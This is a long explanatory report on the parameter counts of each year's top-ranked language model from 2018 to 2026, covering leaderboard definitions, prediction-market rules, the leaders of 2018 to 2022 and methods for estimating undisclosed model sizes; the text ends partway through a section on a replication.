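# How often the best language model of the year has been small or very large

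## How to define the best model of a year and its size

A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text. Its size is its number of parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The leading models of 2018 had a few hundred million parameters, and the largest models that anyone can download in 2026 have more than a trillion. Until 2022, most developers published a new model's size along with its test results. Since then, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models have held most of the top places, have mostly not published it.

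A forecaster may want to estimate whether the top-ranked language model at the end of 2027 will have fewer than 100 billion, 500 billion, or 1 trillion parameters. Because many model sizes are secret, a natural first step is to count how many of the top-ranked models at the end of each year since 2018 fell below each threshold. This gives a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. The set of past cases is called the reference class. Here it has only nine cases, from 2018 to 2026, so one wrong entry changes the rate by 11 percentage points. The base rate therefore depends heavily on the definitions of "best" and "size".

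### What the number of parameters counts

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the developer has the network predict each next token in a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Inference is the use of the finished model, which produces one token after another while its parameters stay fixed. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes its models for download (such models are "open-weight"). Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) states that the company trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and that the main phase used 2,048 graphics processors for a little under two months.

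In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model instead divides the largest part of each layer into many separate blocks, called "experts", and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts layer has 256 of these experts. The router gives each expert a score between 0 and 1 by comparing the token's internal representation with a reference vector for that expert. The layer then sends the token to the eight experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. A further shared expert processes every token.

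DeepSeek-V3 therefore has two sizes. It stores 671 billion parameters in total. Only 37 billion of these, about one eighteenth, are active, meaning that the model uses them to process a given token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on recombining DeepSeek's models. The same paper gives an earlier and smaller example, Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in late 2023 with 46.7 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones.

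If models with fewer than 100 billion parameters count as small, DeepSeek-V3 is well below the limit by active parameters but far above it by total parameters. A model with the same proportions and 1.5 trillion total parameters would have about 83 billion active, so it would count as very large by the first measure and small by the second. The choice of measure can also change which of two models is larger. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 1.7 times as many total parameters as Llama but one eleventh as many active ones.

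A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, while its active count determines the amount of computation per token and therefore much of the cost and speed of inference. From here on, "size" means total parameters, because developers usually quote that figure and "a trillion-parameter model" normally refers to it. The active count should appear beside the total where it is public. Some developers include both in the model's name. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active.

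Distillation is one of two techniques that weaken the link between a model's size and its quality. A developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's ability at a lower running cost. People also use the word more loosely. DeepSeek, for example, uses it for training DeepSeek-V3 to adopt the checking and reflection patterns of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning model.

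The other technique is reasoning. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so it can use more computation on a hard question without having more parameters. The research group Epoch AI dates the first reasoning models to September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini. Many models now run at several levels of effort, and leaderboards list the levels separately, so Claude Opus 4.6 appears once with high effort and once without. Both entries have the same parameters, so they count as one model in a tally of sizes.

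### How three rankings pick a leader

The best-known ranking is Arena, which began as LMSYS Chatbot Arena and later went by LMArena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, the visitor votes for the better answer, and only then do the names appear. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are visible do not count. A statistical method for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into ratings. It gives each model one number and chooses the numbers so that differences between them match the observed wins and losses as closely as possible. On the usual chess-style scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

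1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

The top models have similar scores. On 22 November, Arena (2026) listed scores for 427 models, based on 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and the runner-up had 1,520. By the formula, the leader would win about 51% of direct comparisons with the runner-up and about 54% with the eighth-placed model, which had 1,502 points.

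Votes of this kind measure what people prefer in ordinary chat, which is also how Arena describes its text ranking. Benchmarks instead measure how well models do on fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring key. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Because no two models have taken quite the same tests, Epoch uses a method from school examinations. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, and on how steeply scores rise on that benchmark, and it estimates all three together. A benchmark is rated hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model is rated capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. These ratings depend on each other, but the method works as long as enough models share enough tests. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130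 and GPT-5 at 150.

The third ranking comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a weighted average in which knowledge work, coding, science and a general category count for a quarter each. The company replaces tests that have become too easy rather than using a statistical model of difficulty. Each replacement changes the scale, so a score means little without its version number. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 lowered the best scores from 73 to 50 or below. With version 4.1 in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted the weights towards agentic tasks, in which a model carries out work in many steps. By November the index had reached version 5.0, whose weights Raschka lists.

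The three sometimes have different leaders. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was first on Arena, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, as *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported. The order of these two models on the Epoch index has changed. In an earlier table from Epoch AI, Gemini 3 Pro was first with 153.99 and GPT-5.2 had 152.03. In the data of 1 September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, 153.31 to 153.06, and GPT-5.2 Pro, a variant missing from the earlier table, led the year's releases with 155.07. The two original models' scores moved because a change in the pool of results changed every estimate; neither model had been retrained. The 90% intervals of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro overlap, so the index does not clearly separate them.

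Arena votes can rank models very differently from benchmarks, so they are sometimes a poor guide to which model is most capable at difficult work. OpenAI had no model in Arena's top fifteen on 22 November 2026, though it held second and fourth place in Epoch's September table. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored one point higher on Arena than the company's much newer Claude Fable 5.2.

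Another weakness of Arena is that its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers test several unreleased variants under code names and see the scores in private. A developer that tests ten near-identical variants and releases the one with the highest score has selected partly for luck. Arena marks such a score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after release. Arena also revises its methods, so a past ranking recomputed today may differ from the one visitors saw at the time. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 it began counting votes collected inside ordinary one-model chats, corrected for a bias towards the answer on the left and a bias towards models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. It also said it would add such votes retroactively from March.

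### How ties and display settings decide a winner

Prediction markets have had to define the best model in writing because money depends on it. Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events, lists one on which model ranks first on a given date. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* defines this as the model ranked first by "Rank (UB)" on the Arena leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern Time. If two models tie, the one with the higher Arena score wins, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier. Later changes to the leaderboard do not count.

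"Rank (UB)" equals one plus the number of models that are better beyond the margin of error, so several models can share first place. Arena's rank column now follows the raw score, without ties, and a separate "rank spread" shows the best and worst place a model could hold given the uncertainty. Both displays lead to the same winner unless two models have the same top score. No model can be better than the top scorer beyond the margin of error, so the top scorer always ranked first under the old system and won any tie on the first tie-break.

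On 22 November 2026, after rounding, the third and fourth models tied at 1,512 points and the eighth and ninth at 1,502. If two models tied for first place, the choice of market would matter. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* says that Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, breaks a tie by the unrounded score and then by the alphabetical order of the company names. Kalshi's vote count would tend to favour the model that had been on the site longer. Polymarket also checks the scores at noon, two hours after Kalshi. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) notes that a new leader could appear between the two checks on 31 December.

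A display setting can matter more than any tie-break. The rules for the year-end market, in Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, require the reader to switch on "Remove Style Control". Style control corrects the ratings for how answers look. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang made this correction by adding four terms to the rating formula, for the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold type and lists. The formula can then attribute a win to an answer's length and formatting instead of to the model itself. Length had by far the largest effect.

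With the correction on, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, the small versions in their families, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, as did Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models at the time. So the correction can affect both which model wins and how large the winner is. Arena now shows the corrected table by default, and some markets use it, such as the one in Accrue's *Will Company I have the #3 AI model*. The year-end markets on Kalshi and Polymarket use the uncorrected table.

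Only a ranking of named models can be used to find the size of the year's best model. Polymarket's contract names a company, and a company's models come in several sizes. In late November 2026, Google models held the first three places on Arena, and a bet on Google would pay out the same whichever of them came first.

### The rule for choosing the leader

The leader of a year is the general-purpose language model that ranked first on 31 December, or in early December for 2026. "General-purpose" excludes models such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 671-billion-parameter model built to prove theorems in a formal language.

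For 2023 and later, this report uses the rankings as they stood at the end of each year, where a record survives, rather than later recalculations. If the rankings put different models first, the report includes both and counts sizes separately with each. It does the same if style control alone changes the leader. Using one leaderboard would be simpler, but with nine cases it is better to see how much the answer depends on that choice.

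None of these rankings existed before 2023, so for earlier years the leader is the model with the best published results across the standard tests of the time. This rule is weaker because developers ran the tests themselves and chose which ones to report. Epoch's earlier table scores some of the older models in retrospect, but with little precision. Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters that Microsoft and NVIDIA described in January 2022, has a score interval of 94 to 127. That range covers everything on the table from Llama 2 7B, a weak model of 2023, to GPT-4o mini, a decent one of 2024. Choosing the leader therefore requires judgement, and for some early years a reasonable person could pick another model.

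Several of the strongest models of that period never reached the public. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's PaLM appeared in papers with full test results, and Epoch marks all three as unreleased. Before 2023, an unreleased model can be the leader because the rule uses published results, but the best model that people could use at the time should be listed alongside it.

From 2023 on, only publicly available models count. Arena's policy provides a usable definition, which requires that the public can download the model, access it through a paid API or use it in a public service. Arena also accepts a model before release if the developer commits to opening access within two weeks. A stronger model that a company keeps for its own use has no public rank and is excluded. This probably biases the later record towards smaller models, because a company can train a very large model, distill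 it into a smaller one and release only the smaller one.

### Size bands and relative size

Each size band below is ten times as wide as the one before. Narrower bands would be too precise, because most sizes since 2023 are outsiders' estimates, which can easily be off by a factor of two or three. The sizes of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from Willison's *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”* (2026).

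| Total parameters | Label | Open-weight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 billion | Small | Granite 4.1 8B |
| 10 billion to 100 billion | Small | Qwen 3.8 27B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| 100 billion to 1 trillion | Neither | Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), GLM-5.2 (753 billion) |
| 1 trillion to 10 trillion | Very large | DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion) |
| Above 10 trillion | Very large | – |

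A model exactly on a boundary belongs to the higher band, except that a model with exactly 10 trillion parameters belongs to the lower one. The 500-billion line from the opening question splits the middle band, so it needs a separate count. Errors in size estimates also matter most at this line, because a model estimated at 400 billion parameters could well have 600 billion.

Any fixed size threshold is flawed because typical model sizes have grown more than a thousandfold since 2018. A leader with 300 million parameters that year was small by any of these thresholds, but it may have been among the largest language models in existence. Counting 2018 as a win for a small model is correct but nearly useless, because nobody had a model with 100 billion parameters. Such early years raise the base rate for small leaders without showing that a small model can beat a large one.

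A model's relative size is its total parameters divided by those of the largest language model known at the time. A 300-million-parameter model that was the largest of its day has a relative size of 1, while Qwen 3.8 27B, measured against DeepSeek V4 Pro, has a relative size of 0.016. Both models are small by the fixed cutoff, but only a win by Qwen would be evidence that a small model can be the best when large ones are available.

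The fixed threshold is still useful because the question about 2027 asks for an absolute number. Relative size helps to decide which past years deserve weight in answering it. However, relative size can mislead because the largest known model is often a mixture-of-experts model, which has a huge total parameter count but uses relatively few of those parameters for each token. Compared with it, every dense model of the same year looks smaller than its computation per token would suggest.

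## The leading models of 2018 to 2022

The leading language model had 340 million parameters in 2018 and 540 billion in 2022. Most of the growth came early. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) gives 117 million parameters for OpenAI's first GPT model and 175 billion for GPT-3, released two years later. The sizes of the models from these years are seldom in doubt, but their ranking is, partly because developers often ran the same test in different ways.

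Every leading model of the period was a Transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The "largest model known" below means the largest general-purpose Transformer, because older designs could store far more numbers without performing well. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) mentions a 2007 model that was essentially a table of 300 billion short word sequences.

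### 2018 and 2019: BERT and T5

OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, and Google released BERT that October. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists BERT's largest version at 340 million parameters, while Rae and colleagues give 345 million. Small disagreements like this are common even for published sizes.

GPT-1 and BERT both needed fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task at hand, so each task required its own copy of the model. BERT beat GPT-1 on the main test, a collection of language-classification tasks called GLUE. BERT fills in missing words and does not write continuous text, so a reader who thinks a language model must write could choose GPT-1 for 2018. Both models are so small that this choice would not change any of the counts by size.

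BERT was the largest general-purpose model of its year but not the largest Transformer. In 2018, Google researchers also trained Transformers with up to 5 billion parameters, mainly to try out software that splits one network across many chips. They used these models for translation and one language-modelling test. If these models were counted, BERT's relative size would be about 0.07 instead of 1.

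Three larger models appeared in 2019: OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM with 8.3 billion and Google's T5 with 11 billion. GPT-2 and Megatron-LM were better than earlier models at predicting text without any task-specific training. T5 did best after fine-tuning, which was still how most researchers compared models. It took first place on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) gives its SuperGLUE score as 89.3. The record in January 2021 was 90.0, so T5 was still close to the top more than a year after its release. T5, the largest of the three, is the leader for 2019.

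### 2020: GPT-3

GPT-3 changed how people tested models. Its developers used few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples into the request instead of fine-tuning the model for each task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes eight versions from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) states that average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and rose fastest when the request contained examples. It also calls GPT-3 the largest dense language model then known.

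Fine-tuned models stayed ahead of GPT-3 on SuperGLUE and on SQuAD2, a reading test. A much smaller model also beat it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Rae and colleagues list GPT-3 at 43.9% and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned on question answering, at 48.9%. UnifiedQA has 11 billion parameters, one sixteenth as many as GPT-3.

GPT-3 still has the better claim to being the best model of 2020 because it could attempt nearly any task without further training. Stanford researchers later gave T5 and GPT-3 the same kind of prompts and found GPT-3 clearly ahead, though T5's developers had not built it for prompting. A ranking by fine-tuned scores would keep T5 or one of its relatives in first place, so the leader of 2020 would have far fewer than 100 billion parameters.

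OpenAI admitted users to GPT-3 from a waiting list until November 2021. If only models open to everyone count, T5 was the best general-purpose model in 2020.

Google's GShard had 600 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but it was a translation system. It was also a mixture-of-experts model, and Du and colleagues counted only 1.5 billion of its parameters as active.

### 2021: very large models that did not clearly lead

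In January 2021 Google researchers described the Switch Transformer, whose biggest version, Switch-C, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Switch-C sends each token to just one of 2,048 experts in a layer. It needs about one seventh as much computation per text sequence as the 11-billion-parameter T5, despite having more than a hundred times as many parameters.

Switch-C was never the leading model. When Fedus and colleagues fine-tuned it on SQuAD, it scored 87.7, behind Switch-XXL at 89.6. Switch-XXL has 395 billion parameters and does about ten times as much computation per token. On SuperGLUE, Switch-XXL scored 87.5 and T5 scored 89.3, though the comparison somewhat favors T5, which had been trained on about twice as much text. Switch-XXL beat T5 on three tests of factual recall, including TriviaQA, where it answered 47.5% of questions correctly and T5 answered 42.9%. The extra parameters seem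 to have helped the Switch models store facts more than they helped them reason.

The largest dense model of 2021 was Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in October. It had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3 (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*). During training, the parameters and associated bookkeeping alone took up more than 10 terabytes of memory, and a single copy of the model occupied 280 graphics processors. The developers trained it on 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than were used for GPT-3.

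DeepMind's Gopher followed in December with 280 billion parameters. It beat the best earlier language-model result on 100 of the 124 tasks that Rae and colleagues compared. On MMLU it scored 60.0%, 16 points above GPT-3. The gains were largest in reading and academic subjects and smallest in mathematics and logic.

These results make Gopher the most plausible leader at the end of 2021, but they say little about how it compares with Megatron-Turing. Microsoft and NVIDIA had published only a handful of scores by then, so most of Gopher's 100 wins were probably over GPT-3 or similar models. The widest gap between the two is on RACE-h, a reading exam for high-school students, where Gopher scored 71.6 and Megatron-Turing 47.9. However, the two teams worded their prompts differently, so the scores are not comparable. On four tests without that problem Megatron-Turing was slightly ahead:

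- LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage): 76.6 to 74.5
- Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to): 73.0 to 70.1
- HellaSwag (choosing the likely next step in a description): 80.2 to 79.2
- PIQA (everyday physical tasks): 82.0 to 81.8

Gopher won on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by about one point.

Google's GLaM, another candidate, appeared the same month. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.2 trillion parameters, of which 96.6 billion are active. Du and colleagues tested it on 29 of the tasks OpenAI had used to test GPT-3. GLaM averaged 62.7 to GPT-3's 56.9 without examples in the prompt, and 68.1 to 65.2 with several. This is a solid win, but GPT-3 was already a year and a half old.

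The choice among Gopher, Megatron-Turing and GLaM greatly affects the size record. Gopher has fewer than 500 billion parameters, Megatron-Turing has more, and GLaM has more than 1 trillion, though it would count as small by active parameters. The table at the end of this section uses Gopher because it has the broadest set of published results, but the 2021 entry is much less certain than the 2019 one.

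None of the three was open to the public. The best models people could use were GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Rae and colleagues judged Jurassic-1 generally the better of the two, but the models are so close in size that it makes no difference here which one counts as the best.

### Chinchilla's few days in first place

DeepMind's Chinchilla outscored Gopher on RACE-h with a quarter of the parameters, although Gopher's results had seemed to show that a leading model had to be big. DeepMind had trained six Gopher models on the same data, and the one with 7.1 billion parameters scored 30.6, not far above guessing, while the largest scored 71.6. Chinchilla, published less than four months later, scored 82.3.

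Before training Chinchilla, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022) used more than 400 smaller training runs to predict the best model size for a given amount of computation. They estimated that the best size for the amount of computation used to train Gopher was 40 to 70 billion parameters, and they tested this by training Chinchilla with 70 billion.

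Gopher and Chinchilla had equal computing budgets but different amounts of training data. Training a dense model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. That gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues counted in more detail and got 5.76 × 10²³ for Gopher. DeepMind's announcement (2022) gave Chinchilla's training data as 1.3 trillion tokens, which would bring the rough figures even closer. By the measure used in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, Gopher had about one training token per parameter and Chinchilla had 20.

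| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | Megatron-Turing (530 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.6 | 60.0 | – |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1 | 54.4 | – |
| RACE-h | 82.3 | 71.6 | not comparable |
| Natural Questions (five examples) | 31.5 | 24.5 | – |
| LAMBADA | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.6 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| Winogrande | 74.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| HellaSwag | 80.8 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
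| PIQA | 81.8 | 81.8 | 82.0 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, equally well on two and worse on four. It did worse on only four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. In 2021 a group of 73 forecasters expected, on average, that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that mark 15 months early. Its margins were thin on the common-sense tests at the bottom of the table, where the much larger Megatron-Turing model beat it only on PIQA.

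This comparison calls for some caution. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include some test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues warned of this for the language-modelling tests and put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench. They also changed the training algorithm, the mix of data and the way the model splits text into tokens, so size and amount of data were not quite the only differences. There was also only one large training run for each model. Still, these details are unlikely to explain a gain of 7 to 11 points on the broad tests with the same training compute and a quarter of the parameters.

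The Chinchilla paper appeared on 29 March 2022. Chinchilla led the published results until 4 April, when Google announced PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters that outscored it on most of the tests they shared. PaLM was trained with several times as much compute as Chinchilla, so its higher scores do not contradict the paper's finding that Gopher was too big for the compute used to train it.

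A record of the leaders on 31 December shows only growth, from Gopher's 280 billion parameters in 2021 to PaLM's 540 billion in 2022. It omits Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was the best model in the world by published results for less than a week between those dates. A dense model with 530 billion parameters already existed, so Chinchilla's relative size was 0.13. Of the leaders in these five years with fewer than 100 billion parameters, it is the only one that took first place from far larger rivals. Such a short lead matters little for a forecast about a particular date, but it is the best evidence from the period on whether a small model can lead at all.

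### HELM and the public models of 2022

Until late 2022 nobody had put most of these models through the same tests. For example, the original papers on T5 and on a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model had no datasets in common, according to Stanford CRFM's *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022). The Stanford group published an evaluation called HELM in November 2022 to fix this.

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions, summarising news and detecting toxic comments. Where possible, they measured seven qualities, including accuracy, robustness to typing errors, bias and speed. Each model received the same prompts, normally with five worked examples. Before HELM, the average model had results on 18% of the core scenarios. HELM raised this to 96%.

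"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" compared every pair of models on every scenario and ranked them by how often each was the more accurate. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first, winning more than 90% of its comparisons. Megatron-Turing came second, and the Anthropic model, with about a tenth as many parameters, came third.

The two were about equally accurate on most scenarios. The larger model was well ahead on factual recall, scoring 38.5% against 28.7% on Natural Questions when answering from memory, and 34.3% against 22.3% on WikiFact, another test of stored facts. The smaller model had the advantage that Anthropic had used human feedback to train it to follow instructions, as OpenAI had with text-davinci-002. Liang and colleagues concluded that such training can raise accuracy more efficiently than adding parameters.

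Among the ten most accurate models, all those of known size had at least 50 billion parameters, but their ranking had little to do with size. A 52-billion-parameter model from the Canadian company Cohere was in the top five, while BLOOM and Jurassic-1, with 176 and 178 billion, were near the bottom of the ten. The ranking depends partly on how the models are prompted. OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, scored 79% on HellaSwag when it rated each possible answer separately and 30% when it was given all the answers at once, as in a multiple-choice exam.

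HELM does not show which model led in 2022, because the Stanford group had no access to PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla. PaLM had the best published results, while the best publicly available model was one of OpenAI's. At the end of the year it was probably text-davinci-003 or ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in the last days of November as successors to the model that had ranked first in HELM.

OpenAI did not clearly state how large the later davinci models were. HELM's list of models gives 175 billion parameters for the original GPT-3, called "davinci", but "Unknown" for text-davinci-002. Many people assumed that the later models also had 175 billion because they shared the name. That is a reasonable guess, but a company can change the network behind a product without changing its name.

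If the guess is right, both candidates for 2022 have at least 100 billion parameters and fewer than 1 trillion, but only PaLM has more than 500 billion. The answer for 2022 at the 500-billion threshold therefore depends on whether the best model had to be one that people could use.

From 2021 on, the table gives relative size twice, once against the largest dense model and once against Switch-C.

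| Year | Leader by published results | Total parameters | Largest model known | Relative size | Best model open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BERT-Large | 340 million | BERT-Large | 1 | BERT-Large |
| 2019 | T5 | 11 billion | T5 | 1 | T5 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | GPT-3 | 1 | GPT-3 (waiting list), otherwise T5 |
| 2021 | Gopher | 280 billion | Dense: Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion); sparse: Switch-C (1.6 trillion) | 0.53 (dense), 0.18 (sparse) | GPT-3 (175 billion) or Jurassic-1 (178 billion) |
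| 2022 | PaLM | 540 billion | Dense: PaLM; sparse: Switch-C (1.6 trillion) | 1 (dense), 0.34 (sparse) | text-davinci-003 or ChatGPT (size undisclosed) |

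## How the size of an undisclosed model is estimated

Outsiders don't know for certain how large ChatGPT was in December 2022, or how large most leading models since then have been. They estimate these sizes from a model's price and speed, how accurately it answers questions about obscure facts, how much of famous texts it can reproduce, and what people in the industry say about it.

GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 are good test cases because several of these methods cover them. Estimates for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, range from 200 billion to 720 billion parameters. Estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, range from 1.4 trillion to 5.3 trillion.

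### Price and speed

Every token that a model writes takes up time on expensive chips, so a company cannot sell a very large model both fast and cheaply. In December 2024 Erdil used this fact to estimate the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The starting point was how OpenAI and Anthropic sold their models at the time:

| Model | Output tokens per second for one user | Price per million output tokens |
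|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | – | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Erdil next modeled costs, assuming that an hour on an H200, a leading NVIDIA chip of the time, costs $3. At a price of $10 per million tokens, the seller breaks even if each chip produces 300,000 output tokens an hour, or about 83 a second. A seller can get more tokens from each chip by processing many users' requests together, but each user then gets tokens more slowly. Every model therefore has a curve relating speed to cost, and a larger model is slower at the same cost.

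Erdil calculated these curves for GPT-4, assuming it had 1.8 trillion parameters, and for hypothetical scaled-down versions of it. To run comfortably at over 100 tokens per second and still earn a profit at OpenAI's price, GPT-4o had to be about one eighth as large as GPT-4. That gives 225 billion parameters, which Erdil rounded to 200 billion. He said this estimate could easily be off by a factor of 2, so the range is 100 billion to 400 billion.

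The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain. With a very efficient setup, Anthropic might just have broken even running the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's price and speed, so price and speed alone don't rule out a model of well over a trillion parameters. Erdil guessed 400 billion, partly because Anthropic probably charged far more than its costs and partly because Sonnet hardly slowed down with 100,000 tokens of text in its context. If Anthropic's profit margin was thinner than he assumed, Sonnet could be much larger.

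Other unknowns are the type of chip, how many requests the company handles together, and how many bits it uses to store each parameter. A company that switches from 16 bits to 8 halves the data its chips must read, which can make an unchanged model look smaller.

A more basic problem is that speed depends mainly on active parameters. To generate a token, the chips must read the parameters it uses. At one byte per parameter, that is 405 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 405B but only 37 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek-V3 is the larger model. In a busy service, different users' tokens go to different experts, so the chips read most of the model anyway. But each read serves many users, and the company can spread the experts over more chips.

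Estimating total parameters from active parameters requires the ratio between them, which varies a lot across models. Qwen3-235B-A22B has about 11 total parameters for each active one, and DeepSeek-V3 has 18. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 33, based on the 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters listed by Thompson (2026), an independent analyst who keeps a large table of model sizes.

Comparing the speed of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 with that of open-weight models can therefore give, at best, an estimate of their active parameters. If that estimate were 100 billion, the total would be 1.1 trillion with Qwen's proportions, 1.8 trillion with DeepSeek-V3's and 3.3 trillion with DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The estimate for GPT-4o has the same problem on a smaller scale. Erdil's imaginary models keep the proportions of GPT-4, so if GPT-4o has twice as many total parameters per active parameter as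 GPT-4, its total is about 400 billion instead of 200 billion.

### Factual recall

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to measure total size more directly. (Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, is not the Li who worked on style control for Arena.) Li reasoned that a network can work out the answer to a sum but has to store the year a small museum opened. If that year could be any from 1500 to 2025, storing it takes about nine bits. Li cites research suggesting that networks store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that can recall a larger number of obscure facts should have more parameters.

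The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks which country the mountain Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. The hard ones come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists. For each scientist, the model has to name the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

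Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six "landmark" models of increasing size, from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that can answer it, and the seventh tier holds the questions that none of them could answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro is guaranteed a high score on the sixth tier because its own answers determined which questions went there, so Li leaves it and the other Gemini 3 models out of his main table of estimates. A later version of the paper includes a side calculation that Gemini 3.1 Pro has 7.3 trillion parameters, but this relies on the inflated score. The method is meant for leading models, so the lack of a reliable estimate for this one is a serious limitation.

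In the first version, from April 2026, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer cost one point. Naming a scientist's field without any supporting detail earned half a point. Li averaged the points within each tier and then across the tiers. He did this for 89 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a line to the results:

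accuracy = 0.147 × log10(size in billions) + 0.132

Each tenfold increase in size thus adds 14.7 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li ran the formula backwards. GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%, so

log10(size in billions) = (0.719 − 0.132) / 0.147 = 3.99,

which is about 9.8 trillion parameters. Li reported 9.7 trillion because he used unrounded coefficients.

Running the formula backwards magnifies small errors in the score. One more percentage point multiplies the estimated size by 10^(0.01/0.147), or 1.17, and ten more points make the estimate almost five times as large. A different way of marking that shifts scores by a few points, for example, can therefore move a model from one size band to another.

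The method did fairly well on models of known size. Li left out each open-weight model in turn, fitted the line to the rest and used it to estimate its size. Half of these estimates were within a factor of 1.6 of the true size, and 88% were within a factor of 3. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 79% of the variation in scores, and active parameters explained 51%. Factual recall thus seems to reflect total parameter count, which price and speed don't capture.

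#### The replication and the revised version

Benjamin and Lawrence soon overturned the 9.7 trillion figure in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026). They reran Li's code and found that it raised every negative tier score to zero, which Li's paper explicitly denied.

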